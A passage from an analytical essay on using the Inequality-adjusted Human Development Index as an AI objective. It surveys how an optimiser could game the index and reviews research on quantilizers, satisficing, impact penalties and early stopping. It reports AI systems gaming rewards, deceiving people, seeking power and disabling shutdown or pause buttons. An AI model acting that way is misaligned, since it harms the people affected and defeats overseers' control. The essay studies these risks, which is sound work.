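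Health works the same way. The World Health Organization publishes healthy life expectancy, which subtracts time spent ill or disabled according to severity. If the index used this measure, keeping people alive but unconscious for another year would add little to the score. But a year of a disabled person's life would also count for less than a year of a healthy person's, so a system maximizing the index would give the last hospital bed to the patient without a disability.

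Each new indicator is also a proxy, with its own gap between the number and what people care about. Adding indicators does reduce the gain from exploiting any one gap. Doubling one of three equally weighted scores raises their geometric mean by 26 per cent, while doubling one of twelve raises it by 6 per cent. That would discourage a ministry that had time to game only one indicator, but it would do less to discourage an AI system that could game all twelve.

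Amartya Sen doubts for a different reason that a longer list will settle the matter. His 2004 article *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* argues against a fixed list of capabilities and says people should choose and weigh them through public discussion, for the purpose at hand. UNDP can change its index every year in response to such discussion, but an AI whose objective is last year's index would have no reason to accept the change.

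### Goalposts and ceilings

The upper goalposts have limited influence on IHDI comparisons. Alkire and Foster explain that raising an upper goalpost reduces that component's weight in an arithmetic average, but in a geometric average it multiplies every country's score by the same factor, leaving rankings and percentage changes unchanged. Education is the exception in the IHDI because UNDP combines its two indicators with an arithmetic average. The maximum is 18 years for expected schooling and 15 for adult schooling, so a year of adult schooling counts 1.2 times as much as an expected year.

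The lower goalposts affect what an optimiser would choose. If UNDP moved its minimum life expectancy from 20 to zero, the value of a year of life in Nepal would fall from 360 dollars to about 260. Alkire and Foster considered a minimum somewhere between 14 and 20, because a society where people don't live to have children will die out, but they recommended zero because it is a familiar reference point. Familiarity is a reasonable basis for choosing a scale to compare countries, but a strange one for deciding how many dollars a system should accept for a year of life.

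A ceiling also affects choices once a country reaches it. The cap on the income score stops a rich country from making up for early deaths with extra income, but a country with an income of $100,000 per person could lose a quarter of it without lowering that score. Removing the ceiling on life expectancy would remove the perverse incentive to shorten the longest lives. However, an AI system could then keep raising the index by extending old age indefinitely, whatever condition people were in.

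### Weights and averages

UNDP gives health, education and income equal weight. A designer who thinks this undervalues life could give health half the total weight and education and income a quarter each, which would double the index's implied value of a year of life in Nepal to about 720 dollars. Any fixed set of weights implies a price for a year of life, so people who disagree about that price will also disagree about the weights.

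Martin Ravallion criticised what he called "mashup" indices, whose producers choose the components and weights with little guidance from theory and are limited mainly by the available data. He preferred to report each dimension separately and let readers judge. An optimiser, however, needs a rule for choosing between a policy that lengthens lives and one that raises incomes. Given only separate scores, it could safely rank only policies that improve some scores and worsen none. Somebody would have to decide every other case, which designers who distrust the weights may well prefer.

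The method of averaging matters as much as the weights. UNDP's geometric mean already penalises neglect of the worst component, whereas an arithmetic mean would let gains in one component offset a collapse in another at a constant rate. A designer could go further and score a country by its lowest component alone, so that no gain elsewhere could make up for a loss in it. Nepal's lowest component is education, at 0.320 after the deduction for inequality. But a system maximising that score could let Nepal's life expectancy fall from 70 years to about 44 before the score began to drop.

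### How far to favour the worst-off

If the income component has the repair described above and the Atkinson parameter is at UNDP's setting of 1, a dollar for a poor person in the invented country counts the same as 16 dollars for a rich person. At a setting of 2, it would count the same as 256 dollars, so the system would take 256 dollars from the rich to give the poor one dollar, even if the other 255 were lost.

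Designers most concerned about poverty would set the parameter higher, which stops a system from raising the score by enriching people who already have plenty. But a higher setting also increases the gain from getting rid of the poor. With the poorer half of the population present, the repaired income component is 0.671 with the parameter at zero, 0.557 at 1 and 0.443 at 2. Without them, it would be 0.767 at any setting.

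Fixing this would require changing whom the index counts. If it followed a list of everyone alive on the starting date and gave the dead a score of zero, killing people would never raise the score, but the index would ignore everyone born later. For migration, the economists Michael Clemens and Lant Pritchett proposed in 2008 to measure "income per natural", the average income of people born in a country, wherever they now live. Admitting poor migrants would not lower a rich country's score on that measure, but a poor country could raise its score by helping people move somewhere richer or by forcing them to.

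### Linking each person's deprivations

The IHDI doesn't register when one person lacks several things at once, partly because of how Alkire and Foster designed it. Their index gives the same result whether one first averages each dimension across people or each person's achievements across dimensions. This property, called *path independence*, lets statisticians take health, schooling and income data from separate surveys. It also means that two people could swap incomes without changing the result, even if the swap left one of them lacking health, schooling and income.

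The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which UNDP publishes with Alkire's institute at Oxford, links deprivations within each household. It counts people as poor if their household lacks at least a third of a weighted list of ten things, including schooling, clean water and electricity. NDTV Profit reports that the number of people who are poor by this measure has risen for the first time since measurement began in 2010, in a year when the HDI still rose slightly.

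An index like this would push a system towards helping people with several deprivations at once, whom the IHDI can miss. But it relies on cut-offs, so a system could stop helping people as soon as they passed them. A household meets the schooling standard if one eligible member has completed six years, so a system could teach one person per household for exactly six years. It could also have two households register as one and count the educated member for both. Because all the data would come from a single survey, a system that tampered with the measurements would need to alter only that survey.

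### How the IHDI compares with other indices

Measuring life satisfaction avoids most of these design choices. Surveys such as the Gallup World Poll ask people to rate their own lives, usually from 0 to 10. Respondents can consider friendship, safety or anything else that matters to them, so nobody has to choose the components or set their weights. Sen objects that people who have long been poor or oppressed learn to expect little and may say they are content. A capable optimiser could deliberately produce the same contentment by lowering people's expectations.

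UNDP's own additions to the HDI concern the environment. The planetary-pressures-adjusted HDI multiplies the HDI by a factor that falls as a country's carbon emissions and material use per person rise. According to a Hindi-language ABP Live article (2026), India ranks better on this index than on the HDI, partly because it emits 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, about half the world average of 4.5.

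UNDP's *The Nature Relationship Index* describes the newer measure, which covers 152 countries. Sky TG24's *Nuovo indice Onu sul rapporto con la natura* (2026) reports that researchers examined more than 200 possible indicators and consulted nearly 400 experts from 54 countries before choosing six. These cover people's access to nature, how much their consumption harms it, and how well the country protects it. The world average is 0.59, and Finland ranks first with 0.80, followed by Benin.

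The index has some good defences against gaming. It counts the extinction risk that a country's consumption causes abroad, so a country can't improve that indicator just by importing goods whose production destroys habitats. It also measures whether protected areas cover the places with the most species. Sky TG24 explains that the United States ranks 124th partly because much of its protected land is in places with few species. The country would have scored better on a simpler indicator that counted protected hectares, and an optimiser could have raised that score by protecting deserts.

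The historian Peter Frankopan, who helped develop the prototype of UNDP's nature index, concedes in *Measuring Our Relationship With Nature* that a country too poor to pollute may score well, "though not by choice". The final version still has this problem. On average, countries in UNDP's low and medium development groups score higher than richer ones on the indicator for a climate-friendly economy. UNDP intends the index to be read alongside the HDI, so that readers can see when a good score for nature coincides with poverty. An AI system told to raise only the nature index would lack that check.

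| Index | What it scores | A cheap way to raise it without improving lives |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | Average income | Sell the timber from forests that people live off |
| Life satisfaction | People's ratings of their own lives | Persuade them to expect less |
| IHDI | Lifespan, schooling and income, less inequality | Enrol pupils and teach them nothing |
| Planetary-pressures-adjusted HDI | The HDI, less carbon emissions and material use | Import steel so that another country records the carbon |
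| Nature Relationship Index | Access to nature, harm to it and protection of it | Keep people too poor to pollute |

### Welfare measures for AI

Several groups have proposed using welfare measures to guide AI. In 2020, the engineering body IEEE published IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for developers to assess a system's effects on well-being repeatedly, from design to use, across areas such as health, work and community. Developers use the results to decide what to change, but the measures don't go directly into the system's objective.

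*Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Jonathan Stray, 2020) proposes that companies adapt well-being measures from public policy to the systems that choose what people see online, and involve the affected communities in picking the measures. One of its cases is Facebook, which decided around the start of 2018 to favour posts that got people interacting with each other. The company said that showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, which suggests that a business will sometimes accept a lower score on its usual measure for the sake of a better one. However, comments and replies are only a proxy for good relationships, since angry arguments also produce many of them.

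The 2023 paper *Positive AI*, by Willem van der Maden and colleagues, lists the difficulties such projects face. Designers must model what well-being consists of in a particular setting, measure it there, find changes that improve it, and keep the system aligned with it as people and circumstances change. The last difficulty applies to any index, even one that was good when its designers finished it.

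*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) makes the broadest of these proposals, which is to judge AI by its effect on physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. The paper combines surveys of how people feel with records of behaviour and circumstances. It also proposes a "Return on Flourishing", which weighs a project's improvements to well-being, relative to what would have happened without it, against its costs and risks. Safeguards against unacceptable losses in any area or for any group are meant to stop a gain in one area from hiding serious harm in another.

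A trial they describe shows why the extra areas could help. Researchers assigned people to chatbots with different levels of flattery for three weeks. Those with the more flattering chatbots ended up less satisfied with meeting people in person and more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that counted return visits would have seen a success, but a measure of relationships would have picked up the harm. But Ruan and colleagues warn that asking people whether they feel lonely can miss the slower damage of losing the habit of spending time with others.

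They are ambivalent about turning this into an objective. Their introduction says flourishing should become a "governing objective function" for AI systems, but they also say that Return on Flourishing is not a ready-made reward function, that they have not calibrated its weights, and that nobody has validated it in a field trial. Their caution seems right, because a rough measure can help a company notice that a chatbot is making people lonelier and still be far from safe to maximise.

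### Giving people power instead of welfare

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that an AI increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, instead of working from a list of what makes a life go well. This is similar to Sen's idea of capabilities, but it doesn't require a list of them. The AI also doesn't try to learn anyone's actual goals, because people change their minds and their behaviour is compatible with many different goals.

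A goal, in their model, is any event a person might want to bring about. For every possible goal $i$, the system estimates the probability $p_i$ that the person would achieve it if they tried, allowing for what they know, how well they choose and how others behave. The person's power, in bits, is

$$W = \log_2 \sum_i p_i^{\,\zeta}$$

Someone who can reach any one of eight goals for certain has three bits. The exponent $\zeta$, which Heitzig and Potham set to 2 in their experiment, makes uncertain outcomes count for less. A choice between two certain outcomes gives one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives zero bits, because each outcome has a probability of one half, the squares of the four probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

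To combine people, they write $X$ for the sum inside the logarithm, which is roughly the number of options a person can count on. With the settings from their experiment, the score for everyone together at a given moment is

$$U = -\left(\sum_{\text{people}} \frac{1}{X}\right)^{1.1}$$

The fraction $1/X$ is large for people with few options, so helping them raises the score most. In Atkinson's terms, the aversion to inequality between people is 2, compared with 1 in UNDP's index. Heitzig and Potham chose this value to protect a person's last real choice. Cutting someone from two options to one raises their fraction from a half to 1. Giving more options to another person who has two lowers that person's fraction by less than a half, however many are added, so the gain never fully makes up for the loss. The exponent of 1.1 discourages the system from giving people a lot of power at one time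 and little at another.

Much of the design aims to make the system treat people well. For example, the model assumes that people expect the worst of anything the system hasn't publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham don't claim this is realistic, but include it because it makes commitments valuable. A robot that labels its buttons and then acts according to the labels gives people more power than one that keeps its plans secret.

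The mathematics also implies that the system would avoid offering so many options that people pick one by mistake. It would ask for confirmation too, since this reduces errors and delays irreversible steps. In one simple model, where people give the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, it checks twice before obeying.

Many tricks that raise the IHDI would not raise an index of people's power to reach their goals. A night-time curfew would stop people from reaching many goals, an unconscious patient would have almost no power, and four years in an empty classroom would not give a student any more.

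However, the evidence that an AI would behave well with this objective is limited. Heitzig and Potham worked out most of the incentives on paper, in small idealised situations. In their one experiment, a robot and a human shared a tiny grid world where a locked door kept the human out of part of the grid. The robot had no information about the human's goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. Because there was only one human, the experiment could not test how the objective divides power between people, which is the part closest to the IHDI.

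The paper also lists incentives that most people would find alarming. The system might mislead people about how others will behave if false beliefs helped them reach more goals. It might gain more power than the humans it serves by doing research that only it can understand. It would often disable a button that destroys it, and might disable its pause button too if it estimated that its help was valuable enough. Heitzig and Potham reply that the system would do these things only when they increased human power overall, so it isn't clear that they are bad. But that reply assumes the formula measures the kind of power that matters, and someone trying to pause the system might doubt that it does.

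The formula counts goals without weighting them by importance, so its results depend heavily on how designers divide the world into possible events. If every brand of toothpaste is a separate goal, a reliable choice among a thousand brands counts for about ten bits, while the choice of whether to leave a violent husband counts for one. Sen raised this problem in the early 1990s against economists who measured freedom by counting options, pointing out that three dreadful options give a person less freedom than three excellent ones.

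The formula also gives a higher score when it covers fewer people, because each person adds a positive fraction to a sum with a minus sign in front. Killing someone lowers the score if the list of people is fixed, because that person stays on the list with no power, but if the list grows with each birth, the system has a reason to prevent births. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions of population ethics might arise on a large scale, and they call for independent experts to try to break the approach.

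They don't trust the measure enough to maximise it fully. Their system favours actions with higher scores but keeps some randomness in its choices, partly in case maximising the score would badly damage some aspect of power that the formula misses.

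## The case for limiting how hard the index is optimised

Heitzig and Potham treat limited optimisation as an extra precaution, but other researchers make it their whole proposal. They accept that the IHDI leaves things out, and argue that it can still be a safe target for a system that doesn't optimise it very hard. An ordinary ministry would never consider most of the schemes that raise Nepal's score without improving lives, so a system that stopped searching early, or kept to ordinary policies, might never consider them either.

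### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* to mean searching until an option meets some standard and then stopping. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a person who stops hunting for an apartment after finding one that is good enough.

UNDP's ceilings limit how far higher averages can raise the IHDI, as with income in the nine countries above 75,000 dollars a head, but they don't limit gains from greater equality. If Nepal reached every ceiling with inequality unchanged, its IHDI would be about 0.70, and a system could keep raising it by making incomes, schooling and ages at death more equal. The index reaches 1 only when everybody has the same income and schooling and dies at the same age. Designers who want the system to stop before that would have to choose a target themselves, say 0.500 for Nepal by 2035.

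A target that only requires reaching a threshold removes some of the incentive to cheat. A commenter on the essay *When to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. If pay rises with every extra mark, all teachers gain by teaching to the test. If they only have to reach a threshold, good teachers who care about their pupils can reach it by teaching well, and only bad teachers need to cheat.

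However, even if a system can reach its target without cheating, it may have no reason to avoid cheating. Putting every young Nepali in a classroom without teaching them anything extra raised the IHDI to 0.468. A system with a target of 0.460 could stop there, and probably would if it chose the easiest option that met the target.

A limit on the score doesn't limit effort either. Suppose the system scores 1 if Nepal reaches 0.500 and 0 if it doesn't, and it maximises its expected score. Unlike Simon's satisficer, it would keep looking for improvements after finding a plan with a 99 per cent chance of success, because it could still raise that chance. It might stockpile grain against a bad harvest, or prevent officials from switching it off before the deadline. It would also aim well above 0.500 to make sure that revisions didn't pull the published figure below the target. UNDP's recalculation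 moved India's HDI for 2023 by 0.007.

A threshold also makes gambling attractive to an agent that expects to fall short of it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* cites studies of foraging in which animals that expect too little food tend to prefer variable sources, while animals that expect enough prefer reliable ones. Suppose one plan would bring Nepal to 0.495 for certain, and another has a 20 per cent chance of 0.510 and an 80 per cent chance of 0.400. The system would choose the second plan, because only that plan could reach the threshold, even though its average result is 0.422.

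*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an algorithm that avoids these two problems. Designers give the system a range for the expected total, which can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. At each step, the algorithm works out which totals each action would leave within reach, then shifts the range and narrows it if necessary. With a range of 0.490 to 0.510, the safe plan qualifies but the gamble doesn't. A system whose expected result is already in the range also gains nothing by making that result more certain. But a coin toss between 0.300 and 0.700 also has an expected result of 0.500, so designers would need another rule to limit how widely outcomes can vary.

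A single target also lets the system trade one component of the index against another. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends requiring the system to meet several thresholds at once. It follows the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a framework that sets minimum standards for social needs and limits on environmental damage. With a separate minimum for life expectancy, a system couldn't make up for early deaths with extra schooling, though anything without a threshold would still be unprotected.

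There is also some evidence that learning systems can go wrong with a capped reward even when cheating earns less than doing the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained simulated agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents were rewarded for finishing and for relieving three built-in "needs", such as the need to see something new. Relieving needs could earn at most 0.75 per attempt, and on every layout Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more in total. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs, but in only 2 of 80 when Metoyer added an action that reset the needs directly.

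The best policy would have used the reset once or twice and then gone to the goal, so the reward wasn't at fault. The learning algorithm failed to learn that policy, and the agents' behaviour stayed close to random. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, every run succeeded, but with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 did. These were small grid worlds with one learning algorithm, but they give reason to doubt that a bounded reward is safe from tampering just because tampering can't add much reward.

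### Choosing from what people already do

Satisficing leaves open which of the acceptable actions the system will take. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for this, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. To choose a national plan for Nepal, it would work like this:

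1. Start with the plans that an ordinary planning ministry might adopt, each with the probability that the ministry would adopt it. This is the base distribution.
2. Predict the IHDI that would follow from each plan, and sort the plans by it.
3. Keep the best plans until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction $q$, and discard the rest.
4. Pick one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to its original probability.

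If $q$ is 1, the system imitates the ministry. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that can choose only among plans the ministry might have adopted.

The appeal of this rule is a guarantee about harms that the index doesn't register. Write $p(a)$ for the probability that the ministry would adopt plan $a$, and $h(a)$ for the plan's hidden harm, which is zero or more. The plans that survive step 3 have a total probability of $q$, so the system divides by $q$ to make their probabilities add up to 1. No plan's probability $Q(a)$ can therefore exceed $p(a)/q$, and

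$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,h(a)$$

Expected hidden harm is at most $1/q$ times what the ministry would cause. The proof doesn't require anyone to know which plans are harmful.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans, and one of them would cause a famine that kills 100,000 people. A ministry choosing as usual has a 1 in 10,000 chance of adopting that plan, or 10 expected deaths. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ keeps the 100 highest-scoring plans and picks one at random. If the famine plan is among them, the chance of adopting it is 1 in 100, or 1,000 expected deaths, which is 100 times the ordinary level. If the famine plan has the highest score of all, a maximiser is certain to adopt it.

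To set $q$, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency* that designers choose an acceptable level of risk and divide the ordinary level by it. In this example, designers who would accept 100 expected deaths would set $q$ at 0.1. But Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted base distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. They also worry that lowering $q$ will seem to improve results until a failure occurs, which may be sudden.

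The base distribution is a serious difficulty for the IHDI, because ordinary governments game indices too. If 5 per cent of the ministry's plans fill classrooms without teaching anybody, and those plans score best, they will make up the entire top 1 per cent, and the quantilizer will choose one every time. The guarantee would still hold, but it would rule out nothing, because 100 times 5 per cent is more than 100 per cent. A base distribution drawn from real governments would also include forced sterilisation, which India carried out on a large scale in the 1970s. Quantilizing therefore protects people much less against harms that governments cause regularly than against harms they almost never cause.

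Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. Suppose a disastrous scheme takes three steps, each of which a ministry would take once in a hundred decisions. The ministry would complete all three one time in a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that makes each decision separately could make every step 100 times more likely, and so be certain to complete the scheme. Quantilizing once over whole plans avoids this, but then the system can't respond to events unless the plan already includes a response. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, though it has to assume that harms are independent.

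The guarantee also depends on the direction of the index's errors. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when a plan may be much worse than its score suggests but not much better. If a plan may be much better but only slightly worse, either full optimisation or plain imitation gives the best guarantee. If the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* suggests that a fully general, autonomous task belongs in this last category, because its effects could spread indefinitely. Running a country's development policy looks more like a general task of this kind than a narrow one.

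Carey tested the method in three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, though it was supposed to hop. Systems that fully optimised the score did badly at all three tasks, and quantilizers did better each time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did much better than imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, where theory had predicted the best results and which was the only task where the guarantee applied.

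Nobody has shown how to build a quantilizer that could run a country. In the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one of the researchers behind a related proposal for risk-averse AI writes that training a quantilizer is probably an open problem. Even if one were built, its restraint might not last. MIRI points out that an ordinary satisficer could build a maximiser, since that is an effective way to reach a target. It argues that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation is rare in its base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds a successor.

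### Penalising large effects

Designers could also let the system search freely but subtract points for large changes to the world. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed one such penalty, *attainable utility preservation*, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They give the system a set of side goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. Before each action, it estimates how well it could achieve each side goal after acting and how well after doing nothing, and it loses points for any difference:

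$$\text{score} = \text{gain in the index} - \lambda \times \text{average}\,\lvert V_i(\text{act}) - V_i(\text{do nothing})\rvert$$

Here $V_i$ is how well the system could achieve side goal $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the same for gaining ability as for losing it, so the system has a reason not to acquire power. In small grid worlds, agents with this penalty avoided needless damage even when the side goals were chosen at random.

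In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which penalises the system for making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. The system incurs a penalty for breaking a vase, because nobody can restore it, but almost none for moving it.

These penalties would affect policies for raising the IHDI very differently. The table gives the likely result for each policy, though the results depend heavily on which side goals and situations the designers include.

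| Policy | Attainable utility preservation | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Take control of taxation and the statistics office | Large penalty, because the system could now do much more | Small penalty if officials could take control back |
| Sterilise people in poor districts by force | Small penalty if existing clinics do the work | Large penalty, because it is permanent |
| Impose a night-time curfew | Some penalty if it gives the system more control | Small penalty, because the government could lift it |
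| Enrol teenagers and teach them nothing | Small penalty | Small penalty, because they could still study later |
| Eradicate polio | Small penalty | Large penalty, because no future would have polio in it |

Neither penalty prevents empty classrooms, and the second penalises action against polio, one of the best things a government could do. Designers could exempt polio by hand, but then they would again be listing what matters.

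The penalty also depends on what the system compares its actions with. If it compares them with a world in which it had never acted, saving a child who would have died counts as a large effect, and the system could reduce its penalty by letting the child die later. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

These penalties have a more basic problem when applied to a national index. They suit a robot that should fetch a box without breaking anything, because it can do its job while changing little else. But raising the IHDI of a country of about 30 million people means changing those people's lives. With a large $\lambda$ the system would do nothing, and with a small one it would accept serious damage for a large enough gain in the index.

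### Stopping early

Another option is to optimise the index normally and stop before raising it further would work against the true goal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop. They represent each policy the AI could follow as a point, based on how often it leads to each situation, and the points together form a geometric shape. The proxy (here, the index) and the true goal are two directions in the same space, and the angle between them measures how much they differ.

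If that angle is 30 degrees, any policy change that points within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction also improves the true goal. At first the system can move almost straight in the proxy's direction. Later it reaches the limits of what is possible and has to move along them, turning further and further from that direction. The rule stops the system when it would have to turn more than 60 degrees away. Designers can use the rule without knowing the true goal, as long as they know the largest possible angle between it and the proxy.

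The true reward never fell in any test of the rule. But the rule stops optimisation as soon as the true goal might start to suffer, which is often long before it would. The average loss was between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment, and Karwowski and colleagues found this surprising. Nobody knows the largest possible angle between the IHDI and the true goal, and designers who guessed too low would lose the guarantee that the true reward won't fall.

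### Staying close to a reference policy

Companies that train chatbots already limit optimisation pressure. They reward the model for answers that score well, but subtract a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from that of the original model, called the *reference policy*.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows how such a limit can succeed or fail, using an example with five possible outputs and a reference policy that earns a true reward of 0.31. In one version, the proxy overrates bad outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. As the penalty weakens, the true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. In the other version, the proxy's largest error is on an output that the reference policy already produces often, and the true reward falls from the start. Crediting full classrooms where nothing is taught is an error of this second kind,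 because ordinary governments already run such classrooms.

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proved a guarantee for this approach in *Correlated Proxies*, which they presented in 2025. It starts from the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true goal under the reference policy. Measure both in standard deviations from their ordinary averages. Then the proxy equals $r$ times the true goal plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the goal. The further the system moves from the reference policy, the more its proxy gains could come from that remainder:

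$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The term $\chi^2$ measures how far the system has moved from the reference policy. It is 0 for a system that imitates that policy and $1/q - 1$ for a quantilizer, so we can use the formula to compare values of $q$. Suppose the index has a correlation of 0.9 with what people care about, and the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve.

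| Fraction $q$ kept | Average gain in the index | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −1.86 |

The index keeps improving as the system becomes more selective, but the guarantee is best when the system selects from about the top 20 per cent and is gone by the top 1 per cent. A negative figure means that the correlation no longer rules out harm, not that the system will do harm. Even a correlation of 0.9, which is high for any social index, doesn't justify going as far as the top 1 per cent.

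Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in four realistic settings, including chatbot training. Their penalty compares the situations that a system brings about, whereas the usual one compares individual actions, and theirs prevented reward hacking better. The difference would matter for a national index. A system might act exactly like a normal ministry for years and then order the statistics office to change one table. Almost all its actions would match the ministry's, but that one order would create a situation the ministry never brings about. The usual penalty can also fail when the proxy is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount.

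Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that some intermediate level of optimisation pressure is better than either extreme. In their model, a very capable system with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designers can supply an impossibly large amount of information about what they want. But even with very little information, some combination of objective and pressure gives a better expected result than having no AI. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It shows only that a suitable objective exists. It doesn't show whether the IHDI is one, how much pressure to apply, or whether the improvement would be noticeable.

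### Does an unknown breaking point make a limit necessary?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI must limit optimisation on principle. They reason that no written objective fully captures what its designers want, and that training never produces a system that fully satisfies the written objective. Whether these gaps become disastrous under strong optimisation depends on how the largest errors compare with the largest real gains, which nobody can measure without a formula for the true goal. The point at which more optimisation starts to do harm "cannot be located ex ante", so they conclude that a limit is necessary.

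The conclusion doesn't follow from that premise alone, because there may be no breaking point. Maier and colleagues acknowledge a benign case in which optimisation stays useful, though they think it unlikely for general-purpose systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a simple condition that guarantees safety. Suppose every available policy's index score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. The best policy's true value is then at most $\varepsilon$ above its score. The policy that maximises the index scores at least as high as the best policy, and its true value is at most $\varepsilon$ below its own score. Full maximisation therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true value. For example, if the error were at most 0.01, the loss would be at most 0.02.

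The IHDI doesn't meet this condition, because a massacre can improve the score ten years later, which is a very large error. But the condition shows that the argument needs a claim about how wrong the index can be, as well as a claim about what nobody knows.

The case for a limit also depends on the premise that going too far would be irreversible. Suppose another round of optimisation would bring a gain of 1 if it is safe and an irreversible loss of 50 if it isn't. The round is worth it only if the chance of going too far is below about 2 per cent. If the damage could be undone and the loss were only 2, the round would be worth it up to a chance of one in three. Designers who can undo the damage can also look for the point where optimisation starts to do harm as they go, for instance by testing what pupils have learned each year and changing course if enrolment rises while learning doesn't.

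Maier and colleagues argue for irreversibility. They expect capable systems to resist correction, because a system that people can switch off or modify will usually achieve less of its objective. Their conclusion is reasonable for such a system, but the case for a fixed limit is much less clear for a weaker one that officials can reliably stop.

It is also hard to decide where to put the limit without knowing where the breaking point is. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model, but setting a margin requires some estimate of the breaking point. The rule from Karwowski and colleagues partly solves this because it needs only a bound on how far the proxy and the goal diverge, though someone would still have to estimate that bound for the IHDI.

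### What restraint costs

Limiting the system prevents some real improvements as well as false ones. Suppose an unrestricted system could add ten real years to Nepal's life expectancy, and limiting it lost the same share of that gain as early stopping lost in the experiments. The average Nepali would then live one to four and a half years less than they could have. Marklund and colleagues say that reducing the risk without this loss is an important open problem.

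The loss may be small when the best plans resemble ordinary ones. Suppose the ministry's 10,000 plans would lead to an average IHDI of 0.480 in ten years, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The best plan would reach about 0.519, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would average 0.507, achieving roughly 70 per cent of the possible improvement over the average plan. But the main reason to use a very capable AI is that it might find policies no ministry has thought of. A quantilizer can never choose those, because their probability in the base distribution is zero.

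Competition would make restraint harder to maintain. Imagine two companies that sell planning systems to governments, which judge the systems by the published IHDI. One company lowers $q$ from 0.01 to 0.001, which raises its average result in the same example from 0.507 to 0.514, a difference buyers can see. Its limit on hidden harm also rises, from 100 to 1,000 times the ordinary level, but buyers won't see that unless something goes wrong. The other company then has to lower its own $q$ or lose customers. A rule that applied to both would remove this pressure, provided that inspectors could verify how hard each system was searching.

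## The case for treating the index as evidence of what people want

All of these limits leave the IHDI as the system's goal, but Stuart Russell would change the goal. In *Human Compatible*, he proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, start out unsure what they are, and learn about them from what people do. A system built this way would treat the IHDI as evidence of those preferences rather than as its goal, because economists who had thought hard about human development chose what the index measures. How Nepalis vote and what they complain about would be evidence too.

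### Learning from a badly chosen goal

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how a system could learn from a goal that its designers specified badly. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so the reward she writes includes no penalty for lava. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive into lava if the shortest route crosses it.

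A robot that knew Alice expected to use it on lawns and dirt paths could do better. There, a reward with a penalty for lava would have produced the same routes as a reward without one, so her leaving out the penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

People make similar inferences in conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Inverse reward design applies this kind of reasoning to goals:

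1. List the true goals the designers might have, with a probability for each.
2. For every proxy they could have chosen, predict what a system following it would do in the situations they had in mind.
3. Assume that designers are more likely to choose a proxy if their true goal rates that behaviour highly.
4. Given the proxy they actually chose, update the probability of each true goal.
5. In a new situation, pick the plan that does best under the least favourable goal that is still plausible.

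For step 3, write $V_w(p)$ for how good the behaviour produced by proxy $p$ would be, in the expected situations, if the true goal were $w$. The probability that designers with goal $w$ choose $p$ is

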